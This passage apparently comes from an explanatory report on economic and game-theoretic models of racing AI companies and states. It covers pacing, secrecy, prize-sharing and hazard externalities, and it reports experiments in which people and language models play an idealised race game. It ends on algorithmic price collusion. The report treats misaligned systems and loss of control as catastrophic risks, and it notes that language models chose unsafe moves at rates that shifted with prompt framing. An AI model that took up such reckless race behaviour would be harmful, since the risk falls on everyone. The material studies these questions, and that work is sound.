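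In the middle region, the game resembles an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader waits at the safe level while its rival catches up. If the rival then starts pacing too, the wait leads to permanent safety. If the rival races on, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and gets a payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced immediately.

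Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety research advanced at 0.9 of the maximum speed of AI development, the boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms would give up little growth by staying safe, so a much smaller hazard would be enough to restrain them. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance above the safe level, because patient firms care more about the larger dangers later in the race.

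Even where pacing is an equilibrium, firms may not start pacing if AI is already far ahead of safety research. They would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, losing growth while existing systems still put them at risk. If the gap is large enough, they prefer to race. Voluntary restraint is therefore most likely to work if it starts early.

The result also depends on firms being able to see each other's progress. AI companies have internal models more capable than the ones they have released. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm deploys new capabilities after a fixed lag, and its rival can't see them until then. A firm can therefore race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is in the middle region, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough.

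With a discount rate of 3 per unit of time, their formula gives the following limits for the example above.

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | Average length of a race before disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.1 |

Firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater, because a secret lead is worth less if disaster is likely to come soon. Pacing is possible with any lag when the hazard is above 1, and impossible when it is below 0.5, however open the firms are.

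Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators from METR, which assesses the risks of frontier AI. This would work only if the evaluators saw all the important internal work and rivals believed their reports.

### Why openness helps here

Public knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger in the 2013 model, but openness makes restraint easier in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, mainly because its firms can respond to each other. A firm that considers racing knows that its rival will notice and race too, which makes racing less attractive.

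The content of the information also matters, because a race may speed up when a company learns that a rival is close behind and may end when it learns that the rival has stopped or failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States developed partly because it did not know how far the German program had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

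In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a laboratory's warning about a dangerous capability helps others protect themselves but also suggests that the laboratory is making progress. In a numerical example with a subsidy for reporting, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. If the laboratory can also warn defenders confidentially, that share falls to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large.

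Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model. The laboratory would itself suffer from an accident, so it publishes a warning only if the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. A large enough subsidy can make it publish even when the danger is greater.

### Two models of states

Models of competing states differ on whether fear of a catastrophe produces restraint. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, enough fear does. They set the value of winning safely at 1, the value of a catastrophe at −*C* and, in their most competitive case, the value of losing safely at 0.

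Their formulas give the thresholds below for two equally capable states and a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. Higher uncertainty means a given advantage in capability or speed has less effect on who wins.

| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty, winner takes all | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Higher uncertainty, winner takes all | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
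| Low uncertainty, loser keeps 30% of the prize | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

So in the first case, a joint moratorium is stable if the gap between losing and catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. A state that thinks catastrophe could mean human extinction might easily judge the gap to be that large. But the decision depends on what governments believe, and Roussel and colleagues' evidence that governments are becoming more worried consists mostly of polls, open letters, summits and new safety institutes. None of these measures how a government would weigh catastrophe against losing.

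Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race. Two players compete to deploy AGI, which is worth *V* to the winner and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a loss of *D* to both players. If the loser gets nothing from safe AGI, the payoffs are

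deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

following: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* > *I*/π, however large *D* is.

Suppose π is 0.8, *I* is 1, *D* is 20 and *V* is 4. Deploying first gives 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8, while following gives −4. Each player therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from *V* = 1.25 to 6.25. Raising *D* to 100 extends the upper limit to 26.25 but leaves the lower limit unchanged, so a worse catastrophe makes deployment a bad bet in more cases without making the players less likely to deploy.

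The cancellation assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys the same risky system anyway, which is the only reason waiting yields −4. If waiting led the rival to wait too, both would get 0, which is better than −1.8, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each player should expect the other to continue. In *Racing to Ruin* the race is also under way, but a firm that stops can expect a rational rival to see this and follow. Tan's model does not allow that response. It also compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to future research.

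Tan's result is more convincing when a player thinks its rival is reckless, and stronger if the player also considers itself safer. Suppose it believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. With the numbers above, deploying first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.05 × 20 = 1, which offsets the cost of deployment. The player would then deploy first even if AGI were worth almost nothing to it. If both players think this way, each races to protect the world from the other.

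Tan expects verification to slow the race while the players know that neither is close to AGI, but to make them rush when one of them gets close. Tan proposes combining verification with sharing the prize. In the example, the players would wait as long as is best for them jointly only if the loser received about 44% of the value of safe AGI. A penalty for deploying an unsafe system could have the same effect, but it would have to be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, and Tan accepts that no company or state could put up that much money in advance.

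## How much risk three rivals add over one decision-maker

A single owner of several AI companies would have less reason to hurry than any of those companies would if they were competing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much this could change the risk. Gan compares three companies that each choose their own pace with the same three companies under a common rule, which sets one pace for all of them to maximise their joint profit. The technology and its dangers are the same in both cases, so any difference in risk comes from who sets the pace.

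### Danger and safety knowledge

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Each company divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety always gets 5%. The company fixes its capability research share at the start, and customers get the rest. At a capability research share of 50%, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Halving that share delays the end by only about four months, because compute doubles every six months whatever the company does.

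A catastrophe at any company, such as losing control of a misaligned system, ends the profits of all of them. The hazard has two sources. Models already in use are dangerous for as long as they run, and training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

hazard = (danger from existing models + danger from new training) × exp(−*S*).

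A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.

A slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each new level, but it also spends more months exposed to the models it already has. Gan defines the "value of a month", *V*, as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, *H*, the total over the whole takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*).

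At the 18-month pace, *H* is 1.39 and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. One more month would subtract 0.108 from *H* through extra knowledge and add 0.026 through extra exposure, so the net reduction, *V*, is about 0.083 (the figures are rounded). That lowers the probability to about 73%. At much slower paces, an extra month lowers *H* by less because safety knowledge has already removed most of the hazard.

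### When to accept another month of delay

Each company that survives keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. If the companies finish the takeoff after *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ months, the first company's chance of winning is

exp(−κ*T*₁) / (exp(−κ*T*₁) + exp(−κ*T*₂) + exp(−κ*T*₃)).

The number κ measures how much a head start matters. At κ = 0, each of the three companies has a 33% chance of winning the prize, even if one is ahead. Gan uses κ = 0.075, which gives a company one year ahead of both rivals a 55% chance. The prize is worth 3*B*, so its share of everything the three companies have at stake, π, is 0.5.

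Under a common rule, all the companies delay together, so nobody's chance of winning changes. They lose only the monthly discount rate, *r*, which is 0.25%, from a month's delay. They accept the delay if *V* is at least *r*.

Suppose instead that *N* companies decide separately but a lottery awards the prize. A company that delays still loses *r*, but it makes only its own systems safer, and those account for 1/*N* of the danger. It accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least *r*, or equivalently if *V* is at least *Nr*. With three companies, that threshold is 0.75%. The threshold rises from *r* to *Nr* because of the hazard externality, the part of the danger from one company's speed that falls on the others.

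In a race, a company that delays also loses ground to its rivals. With three level companies, a month's delay lowers its chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 3*B*, so the expected loss is 0.05*B*. The company's total expected stake is *B* plus a third of 3*B*, or 2*B*, which makes this a loss of 2.5%. The general formula for the loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. The company accepts the delay if

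*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, which simplifies to *V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

| Who decides | Smallest *V* that justifies a month of delay | With three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule | *r* | 0.25% |
| Separate companies, no contest | *Nr* | 0.75% |
| Racing companies | *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π | 8.3% |

So a racing company would reject a month's delay that cut the cumulative hazard by 8%, even though the companies acting together would accept one that cut it by 0.25%.

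### Racing and the common rule compared

Each arrangement slows down until another month is no longer worth its cost, with the following results.

| Arrangement | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

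Research can continue on a 0.06% share of compute because compute doubles more than eleven times in 69 months. By the end, that share is more than a company's entire compute at the start. This assumes that the companies keep building data centres at the same rate while their models improve slowly, which is doubtful.

The single decision-maker still accepts a 6% risk of catastrophe. It maximises the companies' profits, which exclude both the harm to everyone else and the benefits of AI to customers. If it will delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, the risk rises to 47%, not far below the 53% that Gan finds for two racing companies with no limit on delay. Putting one body in charge removes the pressure to hurry that comes from rival companies, but a government worried about a foreign competitor may still have reasons to hurry.

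The single decision-maker in this comparison also knows how productive safety research is. Gan's companion paper on a single company, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers a regulator that must write its rules before learning this. If the regulator caps the monthly hazard, an 8% risk remains at the productivity bound the paper uses, and customers lose 13% of five years of AI services.

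All these gains from delay depend on safety research producing knowledge. If it produced none, an extra month would only add exposure to dangerous models, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule. This is close to the position of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect catastrophe however many companies there are.

### Why the contest explains 91% of the gap, or 39%

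Competition among three rivals adds 69 percentage points of risk over a single decision-maker, through the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. How much of the increase Gan attributes to each depends on which is counted first.

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 points, or about 91%. If each company instead first has to count all the danger its own research creates, while still competing for the prize, it accepts a month of delay when *V* is at least 2.75%, the sum of the 0.25% discount rate and the 2.5% loss in the contest. The risk falls to 33%. Then removing the contest lowers it to 6%, which is 27 of the 69 points, or about 39%. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

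The answers differ because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger will slow down only if the benefit is three times as large, so the 2.75% becomes 8.3%. Either force alone produces much less risk than the two together. A policy that dealt only with the contest would leave a 12% risk, and one that dealt only with the externality would leave 33%.

### What the numbers rest on

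The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. They come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals that gives them "for the sake of example", along with the assumption of three companies. Gan also imposes the racing speed, by choosing κ so that three racing companies put exactly 50% of their compute into research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce an 18-month takeoff, and what the same companies would do under a common rule. It can't show that competition would produce such a takeoff.

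Nobody has measured κ. If κ were half as large, racing would take 29 months and carry a 49% risk. If it were twice as large, companies would put all the compute they could into research and the risk would be 81%.

If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still leaves a risk of 3.8%, so the race adds 21 percentage points rather than 69. The contest accounts for 69% of that 21-point gap when counted first and 20% when counted second. Averaged over the two orders, the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

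If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, companies won't choose the imposed 50% share at any value of κ. At 10%, a month of delay is worth only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that separate companies would demand even without a contest, so they would go faster than 50% anyway. Risks in this range are realistic. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are between 5% and 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

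The model also has no solution at the imposed speed if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls in fewer months, so hurrying avoids more exposure. If two companies put half their compute into research during a nine-month takeoff, the third would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and lets the speed vary, the model has a solution again in which every company goes as fast as possible, so a short takeoff rules out the assumed speed but doesn't end the race.

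### Does a fourth company make things worse?

With *N* = 1, the condition for a racing company reduces to *V* ≥ *r*, so a lone company acts as it would under the common rule. Gan's results for larger *N* are below.

| Companies | Smallest *V* that justifies delay | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
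| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

Adding a second company accounts for most of the increase in risk. Five companies give the same risk as four, because in both cases safety research takes 5% of compute and the companies can't go any faster.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more companies mean more danger, but for a different reason. In its model, companies divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and splitting the pool among more companies shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of companies, each one races even though it expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win. The same reasoning explains the "suicide region"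 in Tan's two-player model.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are fewer companies than the critical number, it can also make the result safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. With so few companies, a general restriction on computing power could do harm.

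*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. It finds that risk is lowest with one developer, highest with two, and falls with each further rival. In its model, each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but loosening them past an unknown threshold kills everyone. With many rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins, so developers have less to gain by taking risks. If the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and the contest strongly favours the strongest developer, the paper's formula gives a 42% risk of catastrophe with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten.

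Polborn and Gan disagree because their models combine the dangers from different companies in different ways. In Polborn's model, the risk depends only on the most reckless company, so one that goes further than the rest raises the risk as much as if they had all done so, however many there are. In Gan's main model, the danger is spread over all the companies, so each new one reduces the share that any of them is responsible for.

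Polborn's assumption is more plausible if all the companies use similar methods and are approaching the same unknown threshold. If each company's systems can fail for separate reasons, the dangers add up. Gan models a version of this in which each company adds a fixed amount of danger. As the number of companies grows beyond three, each has slightly less reason to hurry, as in Polborn's model, but the total risk still rises, up to five companies, because more systems can fail.

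Polborn's result is also less reassuring than it looks. It describes only the safest equilibrium, and there is always another in which everyone abandons restraint. It also assumes that the most eager player's desire to win stays constant, but a new entrant might be more reckless than anyone already in the race.

Competition can also make companies too slow to deploy AI. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that rivals may deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, especially if their technologies are alike, but may also wait in order to learn from each other's experiments. In Gan's model, companies learn nothing from their rivals' experience, so they don't have this reason to wait.

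### If one company slows down

In Gan's model, if one of the three companies cuts its research share from 50% to the 0.06% set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only to 35%. The risk then falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If the one company cuts its share to 10% instead, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

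Rivals need not slow down when one company does. If one company slows down, the others' chances of winning rise. A further head start then adds more to those chances, but that gain is a smaller percentage of what each rival already expects to get. For small slowdowns, the two effects cancel exactly when there are three companies and the prize is worth 3*B*. With a smaller prize, the rivals would speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors are more optimistic and expect competitors to slow down when one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, according to the Harris School of Public Policy.

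If all three companies promised to follow the common rule, each would gain by breaking its promise, because a month of delay at that pace is worth far less than the 8.3% a racing company demands. But the companies in Gan's model choose a pace once for the whole takeoff, so they cannot retaliate when a rival speeds up. The companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can retaliate, so Gan's model may underestimate what voluntary restraint can achieve among companies that watch each other closely.

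### Publishing every discovery

If every company published all its capability research immediately, the race would end, because no company could get ahead of rivals who had each discovery at once. The hazard externality would disappear too. With three companies, each one's research would supply a third of the progress on a shared frontier. If one company sped up, it would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had, and add a third as much danger. Each company would compare *r*/3 with *V*/3, so it would accept delay whenever *V* was at least *r*, just as under the common rule.

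The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning in proposing that companies devote perhaps 25% of their compute to safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used this compute to improve capabilities would be using its own compute for gains it had to share with its competitors. But the group is wary of the United States publishing all its AI research unilaterally, because Chinese companies could use it, and prefers that the country do so as part of an international agreement.

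Publication in this sense goes further than the openness that Emery-Xu and colleagues study, in which rivals learn how capable a developer is but not how to match it. Publishing most work but keeping the latest advances private could be risky, because companies would stay nearly level while each could still pull ahead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model, nearly level teams that know each other's capabilities run the greatest risk. Gan accepts that delayed publication and private research would bring back part of the race.

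### Safety audits without a speed limit

Companies can agree on audits more easily than on a common pace. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by getting ahead.

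Audits could still reduce the risk by making companies do more safety work. If every company raised safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, a slightly larger drop than if one company almost stopped. But the companies would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from customers. With a 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

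Much the same happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the risk to 63% if the companies kept their old pace. But they speed up because further delay is now worth less to them, so the risk falls only to 66%. For improvements between 25% and 100%, this speed-up cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

These figures are based on the assumption that audits change the amount or productivity of safety research. Gan does not model whether an auditor would find a dangerous system or whether a company would stop using it. An auditor with the power to block a release would in effect impose a speed limit, at least on that company.

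## Experiments in which people and language models play a race

The models of racing companies described so far assume that each company works out its best choice. Two papers published in 2026 report experiments on how players behave, one with people recruited online and the other with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Both experiments used the same game, from a family of models by The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his colleagues.

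### Races in which players copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that lasts many rounds. A Safe player pays for precautions and advances at speed 1. An Unsafe player pays nothing and advances at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players compare their results with those of others and tend to copy whatever has worked better, rather than calculate their best move.

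Suppose the prize for winning is much larger than anything players earn along the way. Two Safe players finish together and split it. Two Unsafe players also split it, but they finish *s* times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*. Measured per round, Safe is better for everyone if 1 > (1 − *p*)*s*, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe behaviour needs a higher risk than this in order to spread. A Safe player gets half the prize against another Safe player and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe player gets the whole prize against a Safe player and half against an Unsafe one. If a player is equally likely to meet either, Safe does better only if

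*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When Unsafe players are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. In this range, all the players would be better off if everyone were Safe, but they become Unsafe by copying successful players. With five players, the zone extends up to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an Unsafe player who wins. Below 33%, enforcing safety would lower the players' average payoff, though this calculation leaves out harm to anyone else.

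*Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) found much less Unsafe behaviour in markets where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

### The game and a race worked by hand

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turns the model into a game for two people, each playing a company. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length is nine. The player with more steps wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. Players also earn a few points every round.

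| Points per round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Play Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Play Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose all its points from the race, but a loser faces no such risk. The probability of a setback is the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% cap, two Unsafe choices out of five carry a 24% risk.

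Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 points with a 10% cap, 27 with a 60% cap and 7 with a 90% cap. The higher caps would produce an assurance game if these were the only two strategies, but players can change their choice every round. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 60% cap, that move carries a risk of less than 7%.

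A short race shows how falling behind changes a player's choice between Safe and Unsafe. Suppose the cap is 60% and, unlike the players in the experiment, A and B know that the race will end after round five. Both play Safe for three rounds. In round four A plays Safe again and B plays Unsafe, so A has 4 steps and B has 4.5. The table gives their expected points for the whole race, A's first, for each pair of choices in round five.

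| Round five | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Safe** | 4.6, 93.6 | 4.2, 81.9 |
| **A plays Unsafe** | 49.3, 49.3 | 5.6, 81.6 |

If both play Safe, B wins and A keeps only the 4.6 points it earned along the way. If only A plays Unsafe, it can catch up and share the prize. If both play Unsafe, A still loses, but it earns slightly more than it would by playing Safe and runs no risk. So A plays Unsafe whatever B does.

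If A played Safe, B would do better to protect its lead by playing Safe too, because another Unsafe move would double B's risk of a setback. But B can expect A to play Unsafe, and then Unsafe is better for B as well, by 81.6 points to 49.3. If the players had been level before round five, both would also have had reason to play Unsafe, so Safe is the better choice only for a leader that expects its rival to play Safe.

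### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The rates below exclude the first round.

| Risk cap | Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, but they found no difference. They added the 10% cap later, and people chose Unsafe somewhat more often under that cap. Willingness to take risks, measured before the race by a choice between six gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices.

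The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just played Safe and were roughly level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 83% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two people who both tend to choose Unsafe will appear to be copying each other. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the odds were only about 33% higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

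The evidence on lagging is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, being one step behind was associated with 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant, and was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han excluded each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these effects only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

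### A private risk and a two-pound prize

In this game a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* a catastrophe at one company ends every company's profits. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a rival, not how they behave when one player's recklessness can ruin everyone.

The difference matters because losing the race protects a player from a setback in this game, but coming second would not protect a real company from a shared catastrophe. In an evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret their results, the best strategy under a 90% cap is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against a player who always chooses Unsafe, this strategy never faces a setback because it stays half a step behind.

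If the danger were shared, people might take less risk to avoid harming someone else, or more because they would bear only part of the harm. Han and colleagues tried a version of their 2019 model in which a setback also wipes out the Safe rival's earnings. When the prize was close, this made little difference, because a Safe player who had lost the race had little income to wipe out. When the prize was distant, Unsafe became more common, because being careful no longer protected a player's income.

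Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Some people may have chosen Unsafe only because it paid more each round. A player alone in the race would win the prize anyway and would have little reason to risk losing it, but Fernández Domingos and Han did not test this.

The prize was worth £2, and players could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes. They had two minutes for each decision and could not talk to each other. An AI company has far more to lose, and it has regulators, a reputation and employees who may object. But its investors may push it to go faster, so the results could be wrong in either direction.

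### What language models did

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-company game, each against a copy of itself. The table compares the models with the people in the earlier experiment. For the last column, Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice and measured which information it relied on most.

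| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Lead or lag |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Rival's last move |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Risk cap |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Risk cap |

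GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it did not play like a person. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the statistical model's predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People's play also varied much more. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found that people's races covered all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

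Raising the cap affected the language models very differently. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time with a 10% cap and almost never with a 90% cap. Both copies did this, so the rival's last move predicts Claude's choices mainly because both depend on the cap. Gemini 3 Flash's Unsafe rate fell from 100% to 54% as the cap rose, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%. The evolutionary model with strong copying of success predicts Unsafe rates of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three caps, far from what people and most of the language models did.

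These differences do not show which company's AI is safer. Pham and colleagues found that describing the game differently could change a model's choices, at least for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the seven. It never chose Unsafe when the game was about technology, but did so up to about a third of the time when the same rules were presented with a different story. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the table may understand the game better, but a low Unsafe rate could still reflect the wording rather than a judgement about risk. Each model also played only against a copy of itself, so the results cannot show whether a cautious model would stay cautious against a reckless one from another company.

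### Three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with more than two companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. GPT-5.4-nano did choose it much more often with more than two companies than with two, when its rate was 54%. That would fit the prediction by Han and colleagues that larger groups are more dangerous. But the two-company races were a separate test, and adding companies also changes the payoffs. If everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 point a round with two companies, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five. The model may therefore have chosen Unsafe more often because Safe was less rewarding relative to Unsafe, rather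 than because it had more rivals.

GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was about the same in every position. Instructions had a much larger effect than position. GPT-5.4-nano's Unsafe rate fell to about 3% when Pham and colleagues told it that its company's executive was cautious, and rose to 99% when they described the executive as a risk-taker.

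## Pricing algorithms that reach monopoly prices without an agreement

Many shops, hotels and petrol stations use software to set their prices. In simulated markets, pricing programs used by rival firms have raised prices most of the way to what a single owner of them all would charge, without exchanging messages. Economists call this *algorithmic collusion*. Data from German petrol stations suggest that it also happens in real markets. Algorithmic collusion is the best-measured case of separate firms producing the outcome that a single actor would.

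### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Suppose two firms sell similar products to 100 potential customers, and each unit costs 1 to make. A firm that lowers its price wins customers from its rival and some who would otherwise buy nothing. The numbers below describe the market that *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated, scaled up to 100 customers as in a later experiment with language models.

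The *competitive price* is 1.47, the Nash equilibrium if the firms set prices only once. Each firm earns a profit of 22.3 at that price. The *monopoly price* is 1.92, which a single owner of both firms would charge to maximise their joint profit. Each firm then earns 33.8. About 6 of the 100 customers buy nothing at the competitive price, compared with 27 at the monopoly price.

| Profits, A's first | B charges 1.92 | B charges 1.47 |
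|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.92** | 33.8, 33.8 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **A charges 1.47** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so two firms that meet once should both charge the competitive price, 1.47. If they meet repeatedly, they may charge more. When B charges 1.92, A's most profitable response is 1.66, which raises its profit for that round by 7.4. But A loses 11.5 if both firms then charge the competitive price for even one round, so a firm that expects this has a reason to keep its price high.

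Calvano and colleagues measure collusion with a profit-gain index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. If each firm in the example earns 32, the index is about 0.85.

### How Q-learning works

The programs in the 2020 experiment used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with a row for every possible pair of prices from the previous round and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of all future profits from charging that price after that pair of prices, with profits discounted by 5% a round.

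After each round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row).

The learning rate, α, is 0.15 in the main experiment. Suppose the old estimate is 600, the profit is 30 and the best estimate in the next row is 640. The new estimate is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 640) = 605.7.

The program sometimes chooses a price at random, because if it always chose the one with the highest estimate, it would never test whether another was better. It chooses at random almost all the time at first, but only about 2% of the time after a million rounds. It starts with no information about the market, and nothing in its design favours collusion. It treats the rival's last price like any other information about the situation.

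### High prices, punishment and forgiveness

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, usually until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average index was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the combination they studied most closely, it fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. More competitors helped customers, but four firms still kept more than half of the extra profit a monopolist could have made.

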